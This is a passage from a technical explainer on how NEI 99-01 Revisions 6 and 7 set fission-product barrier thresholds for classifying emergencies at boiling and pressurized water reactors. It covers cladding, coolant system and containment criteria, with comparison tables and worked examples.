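The boiling water reactor table has no thresholds for core exit thermocouple readings and relies more on water level. The cladding is in Potential Loss if operators cannot restore the water level and keep it above the top of the active fuel. It is also in Potential Loss if they cannot determine the level, because they then cannot tell whether the core has enough cooling.

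To decide that they "cannot restore" the water level, operators have to assess the equipment as well as read the level. High pressure in the vessel can prevent low-pressure pumps from adding water, so operators may have to open relief valves first, after which the level may recover. NEI therefore does not count the threshold as met just because the level is currently below the top of the fuel. Operators first reduce the pressure, or try to, and see whether the pumps can restore the level. They don't have to wait if no low-pressure pump is available. In either case, the threshold is met as soon as it is clear that the water will not get back above the fuel.

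Fuel above the water in a boiling water reactor can remain undamaged because steam rising from the covered part of the core cools it. In his 2026 question to the NRC about Revision 7, Young explains that the procedures define the minimum water level at which this steam can keep the uncovered cladding at or below 1,500°F. The top of the active fuel is higher than that level, so setting Potential Loss there is cautious.

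If the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction, operators may deliberately lower the water level in the core to reduce the reactor's power. The procedures may then direct them to hold the level between the top of the fuel and the minimum for steam cooling. Under Revision 6, users classify such an event in category S, which covers failures to shut down the reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Draft G of NEI 99-01* (2022), an early version of Revision 7, states more explicitly that the barrier threshold is not met as long as operators keep the level within the range in the procedure.

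In Revision 6, the threshold for Loss of the cladding is an instruction in the emergency procedures to flood the containment, which operators reach when they cannot restore adequate cooling. In Revision 7, it is the requirement to start the severe accident guidelines, a separate set of instructions for accidents in which core damage has occurred or may be unavoidable. The change followed a revision of the industry's procedures for boiling water reactors.

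### Using containment radiation to judge the cladding

Radiation monitors inside the containment can also reveal damaged cladding. Coolant that leaks into the building carries fission products, and the radiation level depends partly on how much of the cladding has failed.

Each plant calculates the threshold reading in advance. Its engineers assume that all of the coolant escapes into the containment at once and that the coolant's iodine and noble gases spread through the containment air. Under Revision 6, they assume that the coolant contains 300 microcuries of dose-equivalent iodine-131 per gram. Under Revision 7, they assume 2 percent cladding failure instead, but may still use the older value.

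Real leaks seldom match this calculation. If only a tenth of the coolant has leaked out, its concentration of radioactive material would have to be about ten times higher to produce the same reading from the material in the air. That would correspond to roughly 20 percent cladding failure instead of 2 percent. During a slow leak, the monitor can therefore read low despite considerable cladding damage.

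*NEI responses to the NRC staff comments on NEI 99-01, Revision 7* (Young, 2024) lists other processes that affect the reading, namely water sprays, deposits on surfaces, leakage from the building, air currents and filters. In a boiling water reactor, the pool that condenses steam may also affect it. Revision 7 therefore warns users that the actual damage may be higher or lower than the percentage that corresponds to the reading.

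NEI's 2022 draft of Revision 7 had no coolant-activity or containment-radiation thresholds for the cladding. NRC staff wanted to keep the containment monitors, and the final version kept both kinds of threshold. An imperfect monitor still has some value because it does not depend on the water-level instruments or the core exit thermocouples.

### Leaks from a pressurized water reactor

For the coolant system, operators need to distinguish a leak the plant can handle from one that threatens the core. In a pressurized water reactor, charging pumps continuously add water to the system, and operators monitor the water balance through the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure. If a leak outpaces the running pump, the level falls and operators start a standby pump. A larger leak requires the emergency core cooling system, whose pumps and tanks inject much more water.

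Revision 6 turns these two responses into thresholds. The coolant system is in Potential Loss if a leak requires a standby charging pump, and in Loss if it requires emergency core cooling. Plants can add a leak rate of 50 gallons a minute, or another suitable value, as an alternative threshold for Potential Loss. These thresholds apply only to leaks that operators cannot isolate by closing valves. They apply wherever the water goes, including through a broken steam generator tube.

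Revision 7 moves both thresholds. Needing emergency core cooling is now a Potential Loss, while a leak that needs only a standby charging pump no longer affects the barrier's status. For Loss, the coolant must have lost its subcooling, the number of degrees by which it is below its boiling point:

subcooling = boiling point at the current pressure − coolant temperature

If the pressure is 2,250 pounds per square inch and the hottest coolant is at 618°F, the subcooling is about 35°F. A leak lowers the pressure, which lowers the boiling point. If the pressure falls to 1,000 pounds per square inch, the boiling point is about 545°F, and the coolant starts to boil unless it has cooled by more than 70°F.

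In 2012, NEI wrote that a leak large enough to need emergency core cooling "clearly represents a loss" of the barrier. In 2024, it explained the change by saying that lost subcooling is the fundamental sign that the available pumps cannot keep up with the leak. If emergency pumps start and maintain both pressure and water, they are keeping up with the leak. NEI also considers the need for emergency core cooling a better match for the level of risk an Alert represents than the need for a standby pump. It attributes both changes to operating experience but cites no particular incidents.

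The change affects the emergency class in a few cases. If the coolant system is the only barrier affected, a leak that needs emergency core cooling is an Alert under either revision, because a Potential Loss or a Loss is enough for an Alert. A leak that needs only a standby pump used to be an Alert and now has no class in the matrix.

The distinction can also decide whether an event is classified as a General Emergency. Suppose the cladding is lost, the containment is potentially lost, and a leak requires emergency core cooling but the coolant is still subcooled. Under Revision 6, this is a General Emergency because the cladding and the reactor coolant system both count as lost. Under Revision 7, only the cladding does, so the event is a Site Area Emergency. This combination should be uncommon, because the coolant has usually stopped being subcooled before the fuel gets hot enough for its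 cladding to fail. It could occur if the cladding failed for a reason other than overheating, or if the pumps restored subcooling after the damage.

The new threshold also has a weakness, because an operator who follows its wording could declare a barrier lost before anything has leaked. NEI's draft explains the threshold in terms of leaks, but the wording requires only a loss of subcooling. Coolant can also lose its subcooling by getting hotter, for example after the steam generators stop removing heat. That loss of cooling would be serious even without a leak.

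### Thermal shock and valves opened on purpose

A coolant system can be in Potential Loss without leaking. One example is pressurized thermal shock, which occurs when cold water rapidly cools a reactor vessel that is still under high pressure. The inner surface of the vessel wall cools first, but the hotter outer part keeps it from shrinking, and the resulting stress adds to the stress from the pressure. If years of neutron radiation have made the steel more brittle, a small existing crack could then grow through the wall.

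Each plant sets a limit on the cooling rate or uses other signs from its procedures. Some procedures apply only above a certain pressure, such as 300 pounds per square inch, and the threshold then needs the same condition. Without that condition, operators could declare a Potential Loss when the pressure was too low to create the danger the threshold is meant to represent. Revision 7 leaves the threshold unchanged.

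Operators may also open the coolant system themselves. If a pressurized water reactor has no water for its steam generators, its procedures may require "feed and bleed" cooling. Operators inject water into the reactor and let hot coolant out through a relief valve on the pressurizer, which carries heat away from the core. NEI's 2022 draft counts this as a Loss of the coolant system. Operators could close the valve, but that would stop the cooling, so the draft treats the path as one they cannot isolate.

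By contrast, a relief valve that opens briefly and closes as designed doesn't count as leakage. Feed and bleed can result in a Loss even when operators do exactly what they should, because the status describes whether the system can hold fission products. It can't do that well with a valve held open, even if opening the valve is the best way to protect the fuel.

### Pressure, breaks and depressurization in boiling water reactors

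Subcooling is a poor test in a boiling water reactor because the coolant boils during normal operation. The first sign of a leak may be rising pressure in the drywell, the part of the containment around the vessel. The coolant system is in Loss when leaking coolant raises drywell pressure to the point at which emergency cooling starts automatically. A pressure rise with another cause, such as a failure of the equipment that cools the drywell's air, does not count.

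Revision 7 keeps this threshold at Loss, so similar events are now rated differently at the two reactor types. A leak that triggers emergency cooling is a Loss under the drywell pressure threshold at a boiling water reactor, but only a Potential Loss at a pressurized water reactor that has kept its subcooling. This difference does not change the emergency class if the coolant system is the only barrier involved, but it can if other barriers are involved too.

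If a steam or water line that leaves the containment breaks outside the drywell, the escaping coolant may not raise the pressure inside the drywell. A break in one of the large high-pressure lines, such as the main steam lines, the feedwater lines and the steam lines to some emergency pumps, is a Loss if operators cannot isolate it. In its 2022 draft, NEI specified that operators should count the barrier as lost as soon as they know they cannot isolate the break, and in all cases within 15 minutes of the first signs.

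Smaller leaks outside the containment can put the coolant system into Potential Loss. Operators look for temperatures or radiation levels in rooms along the pipes that exceed the highest values expected in normal operation. They also have to confirm that the source is a pipe connected to the reactor vessel. Under NEI's criterion, a pipe is connected if lowering the pressure in the vessel would reduce the flow from the leak. Heat caused by a failed ventilation fan would not meet this criterion.

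Operators can also cause a Loss by depressurizing the reactor in an emergency. They open safety relief valves and keep them open, sending steam into the pool in the containment, where it condenses, so that low-pressure pumps can inject water. Nothing has broken, but the coolant system then retains fewer fission products if the fuel is damaged. In Revision 6, NEI says this Loss applies when operators depressurize the reactor. The 2022 draft counts the barrier as lost once the procedures require depressurization, even if operators have not yet opened the valves.

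Low water level is another threshold for Loss of the coolant system. The same reading also puts the cladding into Potential Loss, so it counts against two barriers at once.

### False alarms from radiation shine

Containment radiation can also indicate a coolant leak. The threshold reading is lower for the coolant system than for the cladding, because engineers assume that the leaking coolant contains no more radioactivity than the plant's license allows. If the license limit were 1 microcurie per gram, the assumed iodine concentration would be 300 times lower than in the Revision 6 calculation for damaged cladding.

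This low value creates a problem when the cladding has failed but the coolant system has not. Fission products build up in the coolant, and their gamma rays pass through the pipe walls to monitors in the containment, an effect called shine. The reading can then exceed the coolant-system threshold even though no coolant has escaped.

NEI knew of the effect in 2012. Revision 6 notes that the license limit usually gives readings high enough for operators to distinguish a leak from shine, but that the location or sensitivity of some monitors makes this impossible. It advises plants with such monitors to look for another indication. This advice deals with shine from the pipes, but the pipes can still become much more radioactive after the fuel is damaged, whatever value was preset.

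According to Young, the threshold confused operators in drills and exercises. In these scenarios, damaged fuel had raised the containment reading while every other instrument showed that the coolant system was not leaking. Operators could follow the threshold and declare the coolant system lost, despite having good reason to think it was sound, or they could trust the other instruments and disregard a threshold that had been met. The choice changes the emergency class, because lost cladding on its own is an Alert, but a false Loss of the coolant system raises it to a Site Area Emergency.

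Young wanted to remove the threshold. He argued that the control room already had reliable and varied instruments designed to detect a damaged coolant system, which operators routinely used in their procedures. If those instruments failed, the Emergency Director could still use judgment, with the radiation monitor as supporting evidence. NRC staff had asked for containment radiation thresholds to stay. In the final version of Revision 7, NEI kept this one but added a condition. At a pressurized water reactor, the pressurizer level must also be falling and operators must be unable to control it. At a boiling water reactor, the water level in the containment sump, a pit where leaked water collects, must also be rising.

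The extra condition prevents the false alarm seen in the drills, because shine does not lower the pressurizer level or fill a sump. But it can also exclude real leaks. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a relief valve on top of the pressurizer while the pressurizer level rose. Such a leak would not satisfy the new radiation threshold, though operators could still recognize the Loss from the lack of subcooling.

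No similar condition applies to the cladding. If damaged fuel makes the pipes so radioactive that their shine reaches the much higher cladding threshold, it is correct to declare the cladding lost even though the coolant has not leaked.

### The thresholds in Revisions 6 and 7

The table leaves out Revision 6's row for "other indications" and the thresholds for the Emergency Director's judgment, which apply to every barrier and status. PWR stands for pressurized water reactor and BWR for boiling water reactor.

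| Barrier and status | Revision 6 | Revision 7 |
|---|---|---|
| PWR cladding, Potential Loss | Low vessel level; core exit above about 700°F; too little heat removal by steam generators | Low level for more than 15 minutes without injection; others unchanged |
| PWR cladding, Loss | Core exit above about 1,200°F; coolant activity above 300 microcuries per gram, or containment radiation on the same basis | Core exit unchanged; activity or containment radiation matching 2% cladding failure; low level for a longer set time without injection |
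| PWR coolant system, Potential Loss | Leak requires standby charging pump; thermal shock limit exceeded; too little heat removal by steam generators | Leak requires emergency core cooling; others unchanged |
| PWR coolant system, Loss | Leak requires emergency core cooling; high containment radiation | Subcooling lost; high containment radiation with an uncontrolled fall in pressurizer level |
| BWR cladding, Potential Loss | Level cannot stay above the fuel, or operators cannot determine it | Unchanged |
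| BWR cladding, Loss | Procedures require containment flooding; coolant activity above 300 microcuries per gram, or containment radiation on the same basis | Severe accident guidelines required; activity or containment radiation matching 2% cladding failure |
| BWR coolant system, Potential Loss | Unisolable leak raises area temperature or radiation above the normal maximum | Unchanged |
| BWR coolant system, Loss | High drywell pressure from a leak; level cannot stay above the fuel, or operators cannot determine it; unisolable break in a large high-pressure line; emergency depressurization; high containment radiation | High containment radiation now also requires a rising sump level; others unchanged |

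### Thresholds borrowed from emergency procedures

Operators use many of these values whether or not anyone is classifying the accident. For example, when the temperature measured above the core reaches 1,200°F, they begin a procedure for restoring core cooling. If the same reading also means Loss of the cladding, they don't have to learn a second number or make a separate assessment. Young's reason for using values from emergency procedures is that operators already know them, which helps them classify quickly and accurately.

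Plants that follow the Westinghouse Owners Group's guidelines can connect the two even more closely. Under those guidelines, operators monitor six safety functions: keeping the chain reaction stopped, cooling the core, removing heat, protecting the coolant system from damage, maintaining the containment and keeping enough coolant in the system. For each function, they follow a diagram called a status tree to a color. Orange means a severe challenge to the function, and red means an extreme one.

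The colors can serve as barrier thresholds. An orange result for core cooling corresponds to Potential Loss of the cladding, and a red result to Loss. NEI lets plants use the underlying readings, the colors or both. A plant that uses the colors generally has to adopt all the permitted ones. The exception is the red result for damage to the coolant system, which depends on a complicated curve of pressure against temperature. A plant may use that color for the thermal shock threshold and ordinary readings for everything else.

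The borrowed thresholds are imperfect signs of barrier failure because the procedures they come from were written to help operators choose an action. Operators act on some values well before a barrier fails, and sometimes the right action moves a reading past its usual limit. The thresholds therefore need exceptions for when operators deliberately lower the water level in a boiling water reactor or reduce heat removal in a pressurized water reactor.

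The procedures also change. When the industry revised its guidelines for boiling water reactors, the containment-flooding threshold no longer matched them, and NEI had to replace it. A similar mismatch remains in Revision 7 outside the barrier matrix. Young points out that the procedures for boiling water reactors accept enough steam flow through the core as adequate cooling, even if the water is below the minimum level for steam cooling. Revision 7's trigger for a reactor that will not shut down depends only on the water level. In June 2026, he asked the NRC to let plants change the trigger so that both the water level and the steam flow must be too low. Until a plant makes that change, its operators could have to classify a core as inadequately cooled even though their procedures count it as adequately cooled.

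## Judging the containment

The containment is the hardest of the three barriers to judge, because operators cannot measure its leak rate during an accident. When a plant is shut down, staff can test the building by filling it with compressed air and measuring how fast it loses pressure. In an accident, steam enters the building while sprays and cool walls condense it, so the pressure rises and falls whether or not anything is leaking.

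A serious leak can also come from a small opening. The NRC guide *Source Term Estimation During Incident Response to Severe Nuclear Power Plant Accidents* (McKenna and Glitter, 1988, NUREG-1228) gives the example of a ventilation valve 40 inches across. If the valve closes but its seal fails completely, the gap around the disk amounts to a hole of about 6 square inches. The guide equates this with losing the building's entire volume of gas in a day, which can be 1,000 times the permitted rate. The control room might still show the valve as closed. The guide warns that operators often cannot confirm directly that every valve has sealed, so they have to look for unexpected heat, pressure or radiation outside the building.

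For pressurized water reactors, NEI leaves part of the assessment to judgment. If an accident requires the containment to close, the Emergency Director can declare it lost if they conclude that it is probably leaking more than its design allows. The director considers the pressure inside, radiation monitors outside and the condition of the equipment that controls the pressure. The other thresholds are more specific.

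### Signs of an open containment

In a boiling water reactor, the pressure inside the containment can give two signs of Loss. Leaking coolant turns to steam and should raise the pressure, so one sign is that the pressure does not rise as expected. The other is a rise followed by a quick drop, which may mean the containment has opened. Sprays and condensation can cause the same drop, so it counts only if neither explains it.

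The other sign is containment pressure that does not change as expected during a leak. If it stays flat while the reactor loses coolant, for example, either gas is escaping from the containment or the coolant is leaking outside it.

NEI sets no value for either sign and relies on operators to recognize an unexpected response. They need a good idea of what the pressure should do, which is hard in an accident they have never practiced. A slow leak might produce neither sign. In its notes on pressurized water reactors, NEI acknowledges that a containment can leak too much without a noticeable drop in pressure.

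At both reactor types, the containment is also in Loss if it should have closed but operators cannot shut an open path from its atmosphere to the environment. The simplest case is a ventilation pipe with one valve inside the building and another outside, both stuck open. At a pressurized water reactor, the path can also lead to a room next to the containment, if air from that room can reach the outside through ventilation or leaks.

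A valve that fails to close does not cause a Loss if the pipe behind it leads only to a sealed system. A leak between two water-filled systems isn't enough either. For example, if reactor coolant leaked into the closed water circuit that cools a pump's seals, radiation monitors would detect it, but the containment would not be in Loss unless that circuit also leaked into the surrounding building.

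A coolant leak outside the containment is another threshold for Loss. At a pressurized water reactor, operators may recognize such a leak when the reactor is losing water but the temperature, pressure, radiation and sump level inside the containment have not risen, which means the water is probably going elsewhere. At a boiling water reactor, the leak must raise the temperature or radiation in an area outside the containment above that area's "maximum safe" value. Above that value, equipment needed for a safe shutdown could fail, or staff could be unable to reach it.

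For pressurized water reactors, Revision 7 specifies that a leak outside the containment must also be large enough to put the coolant system into Loss or Potential Loss. It sets the same condition for steam generator leaks that bypass the containment. NEI says this was always the intention.

### Permitted leakage and filters

Every containment leaks a little. McKenna and Glitter put the permitted leak rate at 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the building's volume a day at its design pressure, and expect less at lower pressures. In any accident that releases fission products into the building, this leakage will carry some radioactive gas outside. If it counted as a Loss, the status would not distinguish a sound building from a failed one in these accidents. Operators assess these small releases under category A instead.

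A filter on an open path does not prevent a Loss, because the noble gases xenon and krypton pass through it and can be dangerous on their own. McKenna and Glitter estimate that a prompt release of all the noble gases in a reactor's core could give someone a mile away a whole-body dose of about 100 rem, which is 100 times the dose threshold for a General Emergency. Filters can also become overloaded with iodine and particles, or saturated with moisture from steam.

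Ignoring filters overstates the severity of small, dry leaks. McKenna and Glitter assume that a filter removes 99 percent of the particles from a small, dry flow, but none from a wet, high-pressure flow, which can burst the filter. To allow for filters in the matrix, operators would have to know which kind of flow they had. A dose assessment can account for the filter later, when they have better information.

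### Deliberate venting

If rising pressure could burst the containment, or hydrogen is accumulating, procedures may direct operators to vent gas in a controlled way. At a boiling water reactor, the containment is classified as a Loss once operators vent it under the emergency procedures, even if the gas goes first into the secondary containment, a weaker building around the main one. Revision 7 extends this to venting under the severe accident guidelines. Venting to control pressure when there is no accident does not count as a Loss.

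Under a note in Revision 6, a plant with a pressurized water reactor should add its own Loss threshold for venting if its emergency procedures include venting to prevent a catastrophic failure. The threshold applies as soon as venting is imminent. The note is in the "other indications" row, which Revision 7 removes. NEI's list of changes includes no new venting threshold for these reactors, though the Emergency Director can still declare a Loss by judgment.

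Technicians may struggle to open a vent even after the decision has been made. McKenna and Glitter point out that high pressure triggers an automatic signal to close the valves, and technicians have to override that signal. Without electrical power, someone might have to work the valve with a bottle of compressed gas, close to intense heat and radiation. McKenna and Glitter also expected that some vent ducts could rupture. Many US boiling water reactors have since installed stronger vents.

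Venting can raise the emergency class before any fuel is damaged. Suppose operators at a boiling water reactor cannot bring the water back above the top of the fuel. The coolant system is then in Loss and the cladding in Potential Loss, which is a Site Area Emergency. If the operators vent the containment to protect it, the event becomes a General Emergency, even though the escaping gas may contain little radioactivity. The higher class is reasonable because the fuel is in danger and the last barrier is open.

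### Pressure above the design limit

At both reactor types, the containment is in Potential Loss when its internal pressure exceeds the design pressure. Tests during construction show that the structure can withstand more than this, so the threshold leaves a margin. McKenna and Glitter reproduce estimates of the margin at six plants, with pressures in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

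| Plant | Containment type | Design pressure | Estimated failure pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zion | Large dry, pressurized water | 47 | 134 | 2.9 |
| Surry | Below atmospheric pressure in normal operation, pressurized water | 45 | 119 | 2.6 |
| Sequoyah | Ice condenser, pressurized water | 12 | 50 | 4.2 |
| Peach Bottom | Mark I, boiling water | 62 | 117 (estimate for a similar plant) | 1.9 |
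| Limerick | Mark II, boiling water | 55 | 140 | 2.5 |
| Grand Gulf | Mark III, boiling water | 15 | 60 | 4.0 |

A containment near its design pressure is not necessarily about to fail. But leakage can increase with pressure, and hours of heat and steam can weaken the seals around pipes and doors, so the building may leak badly long before its structure breaks. A threshold near the failure pressure would also leave little time for an evacuation.

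### Hydrogen

If enough hydrogen from overheated cladding collects in the containment, it can burn, which raises the pressure suddenly and may damage equipment. McKenna and Glitter give approximate concentrations for each stage:

- **Above 4 percent:** hydrogen can ignite if there is also more than 5 percent oxygen.
- **Above 8 percent:** the hydrogen can burn completely.
- **Above 13 percent:** the mixture can detonate, depending on how much steam is present.

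They warn that the limits may be lower at the high temperatures and pressures of a severe accident.

Revision 6 puts the containment into Potential Loss when an "explosive mixture" exists inside. NEI's notes set this threshold at the lowest concentration at which hydrogen can burn, not the concentration at which it can detonate. For boiling water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments, the limits are 6 percent hydrogen and 5 percent oxygen. The oxygen limit matters because hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, and most boiling water reactors fill their containments with nitrogen. Mark III containments have a separate limit for the pressure that a burn could cause.

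Revision 7 replaces "explosive" with "flammable" for pressurized water reactors and "deflagration" (burning) for boiling water reactors. NEI made the change to match the terms in the plants' procedures. The new wording should also keep operators from waiting for a concentration that could detonate.

Measures that lower the pressure can make a hydrogen fire more likely. Steam dilutes the hydrogen and helps prevent it from burning, but containment sprays condense the steam. If the gas is 5 percent hydrogen, 50 percent steam and 45 percent air, condensing four-fifths of the steam raises the hydrogen to about 8 percent. The pressure falls, but the containment may now be in Potential Loss because of the hydrogen concentration.

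### Equipment and pools that absorb steam

Under Revision 6, a pressurized water reactor's containment is also in Potential Loss if the pressure inside is above the level at which sprays, fans or similar pressure-control equipment should start automatically, and for 15 minutes less than one full set of that equipment has been working. The 15 minutes give operators time to start the equipment by hand.

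Revision 7 limits this threshold to plants with ice condensers, which use a bed of ice to condense steam. McKenna and Glitter describe a typical bed of about 2.4 million pounds, with fans that circulate the containment's air through it. The ice allows the building to be about half the usual size and have a lower design pressure. NEI gives typical design pressures of 12 to 15 pounds per square inch for ice-condenser plants and at least 45 for large-volume containments. An ice-condenser building could fail early if the equipment stopped removing heat. A large building has more room for steam, so NEI considers design pressure a better threshold for it.

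This can delay the declaration of a General Emergency at a plant with a large containment. Suppose the cladding and the coolant system are lost, the sprays have failed, and the containment is above the pressure at which they should start. Under Revision 6, the plant reaches a General Emergency after 15 minutes. Under Revision 7, it stays at a Site Area Emergency until the pressure exceeds the design limit or the containment meets another threshold. The delay is reasonable if the containment is as strong as estimated, but it gives local officials less warning.

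In a boiling water reactor, an emergency depressurization sends a large amount of steam into the containment's pool at once. The heat capacity temperature limit is the highest pool temperature at which the pool can still absorb that steam without overheating or overpressurizing the containment. This limit varies with the reactor's pressure and the pool's water level. Exceeding it is a Potential Loss, because the plant may no longer be able to depressurize safely. A hot pool also filters fission products from the steam less well. McKenna and Glitter assume that about 1 percent of fission products other than noble gases remain in steam that flows slowly through a cool pool, compared with 5 percent if the pool is at its boiling point.

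### Inferring danger from damaged fuel

Damaged fuel can put a sound containment into Potential Loss. One threshold is the radiation reading that corresponds to failure of 20 percent of the cladding. As with the cladding's own radiation threshold, a slow leak can make the reading misleadingly low.

NEI cites NUREG-1228, by McKenna and Glitter, for its claim that a major release requiring protective action offsite is possible only if more than about 20 percent of the cladding has failed. McKenna and Glitter use 20 percent for a different purpose. They report a consensus that less than 20 percent of the cladding would fail in even the worst accident analyzed, provided the safety systems worked as designed. They therefore classify an accident as severe if the coolant system releases more than 20 percent of the material in the gaps between the pellets and the cladding. This threshold separates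 accidents the plant was designed to handle from those it was not, but it is not a calculation of the dose to the public.

Their other figures allow a rough check. A 1,000-megawatt reactor contains about 85 million curies of iodine-131, and they assume that 2 percent of it escapes when all the cladding fails, so failure of 20 percent would release 340,000 curies. By their estimate, a release of about 1,000 curies in an hour could give someone a mile away a thyroid dose equal to the EPA's guide at the time. The table assumes that all the released iodine is in the containment's air and ignores sprays and settling, which would remove much of it.

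| State of the containment | Share escaping in an hour | Iodine-131 released |
|---|---|---|
| Large dry building leaking at the permitted rate | 0.004 percent | About 14 curies |
| Failed valve seal | 4 percent | About 14,000 curies |
| Large hole | All | 340,000 curies |

The release is far below the guide's level if the containment holds, but more than ten times that level if a valve seal fails. This supports treating heavy fuel damage as a danger to the public before the containment fails, but it does not justify choosing 20 percent in particular. With only 2 percent cladding failure, a failed seal would still release about 1,400 curies.

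A plant that reaches this threshold has already lost the cladding and the coolant system, so the Potential Loss of the containment makes the event a General Emergency. NEI calls this approach prudent.

### Core cooling not restored within 15 minutes

Pressurized water reactors have a second threshold based on the core. It applies when operators must begin the procedure for restoring core cooling, for example because the temperature just above the core has reached 1,200°F, and the procedure has not worked within 15 minutes. NEI counts the procedure as working if the temperature there is falling or the water level in the vessel is rising. If the director can tell sooner that the procedure will fail, the higher class applies immediately.

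For example, suppose the coolant system is already lost and the temperature reaches 1,200°F at 10:00. The cladding is now lost too, and the plant is in a Site Area Emergency. If the temperature is still rising at 10:15, the containment is in Potential Loss and the plant is in a General Emergency. If it becomes clear at 10:05 that no pump can deliver water, the plant reaches a General Emergency then.

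NEI bases the 15 minutes on severe accident studies such as NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of risks at five US plants. According to NEI, the studies found that these procedures can stop the damage in a significant share of accidents, and that the containment is then very unlikely to fail. A short wait can therefore prevent an unnecessary General Emergency.

The wait also uses up valuable time. McKenna and Glitter estimate that the cladding could begin to fail about 15 minutes after the water uncovers the core, and that the fuel could begin to melt in less than an hour. They also reproduce draft results from NUREG-1150, which show great uncertainty about whether a containment would fail early once the core was damaged. These findings are consistent with NEI's argument, which concerns accidents that operators manage to stop, but they explain why the director should not wait the full 15 minutes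 when the procedure has clearly failed.

The General Emergency may still come well before the containment is in danger. McKenna and Glitter cite an NRC working group that studied the accidents contributing most to risk. In most of them, heat and pressure did not threaten the containment until several hours after the reactor vessel failed.

Officials who act early also don't have to rely on dose calculations made during the accident. McKenna and Glitter say that estimates of a release can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, even if all the accident conditions are known. They advise officials to base the first decisions on plans made in advance and to evacuate people within 2 to 5 miles once core damage exists or is projected. NEI's 20 percent threshold and 15-minute test are less cautious, because each allows some core damage before a General Emergency is declared.

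### Core debris in boiling water reactors

In Revision 6, the instruction to flood a boiling water reactor's containment counts as a Potential Loss of the containment and a Loss of the cladding. If the coolant system is also lost because of the low water level, the plant goes directly to a General Emergency.

Under Revision 7, having to start the severe accident guidelines now affects only the cladding's status. The containment is in Potential Loss if operators cannot determine that core debris (molten or broken fuel) will stay inside the reactor vessel. Debris that melts through the vessel can damage the containment directly and release more gas and heat. NEI took the new wording from a decision point in the industry's latest guidelines.

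A plant could therefore remain in a Site Area Emergency after starting the severe accident guidelines, as long as operators have good reason to expect the vessel to hold and the containment has met no other threshold. If they cannot tell whether the vessel will hold, the containment is in Potential Loss. This ties the General Emergency more closely to danger to the containment, but operators must make a difficult judgment about the vessel without being able to see inside it.

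### The containment thresholds in Revisions 6 and 7

The table leaves out the general threshold for the Emergency Director's judgment and Revision 6's row for "other indications".

| Reactor and status | Revision 6 | Revision 7 |
|---|---|---|
| PWR, Loss | Containment should have closed, but the director judges that it leaks too much or an open path remains; coolant leaking outside containment; leaking steam generator with steam escaping outside | Leaks outside containment and through a steam generator must also put the coolant system into Loss or Potential Loss; others unchanged |
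| PWR, Potential Loss | Pressure above design limit; explosive mixture; high pressure with too little pressure-control equipment for 15 minutes; core cooling not restored within 15 minutes; radiation matching 20% cladding failure | "Flammable" replaces "explosive"; equipment threshold for ice-condenser plants only; others unchanged |
| BWR, Loss | Rapid unexplained pressure drop; pressure that does not fit a coolant leak; open path after a signal to close; venting under emergency procedures; leak that raises area temperature or radiation above the maximum safe value | Venting under severe accident guidelines also counts; others unchanged |
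| BWR, Potential Loss | Pressure above design limit; explosive mixture; heat capacity temperature limit exceeded; containment flooding required; radiation matching 20% cladding failure | "Deflagration" replaces "explosive"; operators cannot determine that core debris will stay in the vessel, instead of flooding required; others unchanged |

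## When one failure affects several barriers

The three barriers often change status together, even though they are counted separately. One reading can change the status of two, one leak can pass through two, and a long loss of electrical power can defeat all three. NEI wrote some of these connections into the barrier tables and covered others with triggers outside the matrix.

### One reading that counts twice

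In a boiling water reactor, if operators cannot keep the water level above the fuel, the coolant system is classified as a Loss and the cladding as a Potential Loss. With two barriers affected, the plant goes straight to a Site Area Emergency, skipping the Alert level. NEI calls this appropriate. By then, operators have usually depressurized the reactor, so the coolant system is open, and the fuel is about to lose its cooling.

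An unknown water level also meets the threshold, so a failure of the level instruments can lead to a Site Area Emergency declaration even if nothing has leaked.

In a pressurized water reactor, the shared threshold is the loss of cooling through the steam generators, which puts both the cladding and the coolant system into Potential Loss. Without that cooling, the fuel gets hotter and may damage its cladding, and the pressure rises until coolant escapes from the system. The plant declares a Site Area Emergency because the heat is likely to make both barriers fail, although both may still be intact.

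The two shared thresholds lead to the same class, but the boiling water reactor is closer to a General Emergency. It already has one barrier in Loss, so a Loss of the containment would be enough to reach that class. The pressurized water reactor has no barrier in Loss, so at least two barriers would have to get worse.

A low water reading counts twice because the count measures how many barriers are in danger, and low water endangers two. If the count measured the strength of the evidence, this would be a mistake. The drawback of double counting is that a false reading also counts twice.

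Each barrier has its own threshold for containment radiation, so under Revision 6 a rising reading alone can move a plant through three emergency classes.

| Containment radiation reading exceeds the value for | Status added | Emergency class |
|---|---|---|
| A coolant leak with undamaged fuel | Coolant system Loss | Alert |
| A coolant leak with 2 to 5 percent cladding damage | Cladding Loss | Site Area Emergency |
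| A coolant leak with 20 percent cladding failure | Containment Potential Loss | General Emergency |

Revision 7 breaks this sequence by requiring a second sign of a leak before high radiation puts the coolant system into Loss. Without that sign, and if no other threshold applies, even the highest reading gives only a Site Area Emergency, with the cladding lost and the containment potentially lost. This avoids false alarms, but it makes the General Emergency depend on a second instrument.

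### A leaking steam generator tube

A bypass is a release path that goes around a barrier and leaves its structure undamaged. The best-known example is a leaking steam generator tube. If a valve on the steam line is also stuck open, coolant can escape from the reactor to the outside air even though the containment building is intact.

NEI lists the resulting classes in a table. The steam release must be large enough to make the steam generator's pressure fall uncontrollably, or be similarly large and sustained.

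| Leak into the steam generator | No such steam release outside containment | Steam release outside containment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gallons a minute or less | No class | No class |
| More than 25 gallons a minute | Unusual Event | Unusual Event |
| Requires a standby charging pump | Alert | Site Area Emergency |
| Requires emergency core cooling | Alert | Site Area Emergency |

In the first two rows, the steam release makes no difference because the leak is too small to affect the coolant system's status, and the containment threshold applies only to leaks large enough to affect it. The Unusual Event in the second row comes from category S, which is outside the matrix.

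Once the leak requires a standby charging pump, the coolant system is in Potential Loss, which is an Alert. A steam release outside the building adds a Loss of containment, which raises the classification to a Site Area Emergency. One broken tube and a stuck valve have affected two barriers, though the fuel may be undamaged.

The last row has the same classes as the one above it, but the plant is closer to a General Emergency. When emergency core cooling is required, the coolant system and the containment are both in Loss, so a Potential Loss of the cladding is enough to reach a General Emergency, whereas the cladding would have to reach Loss if only a standby pump were required.

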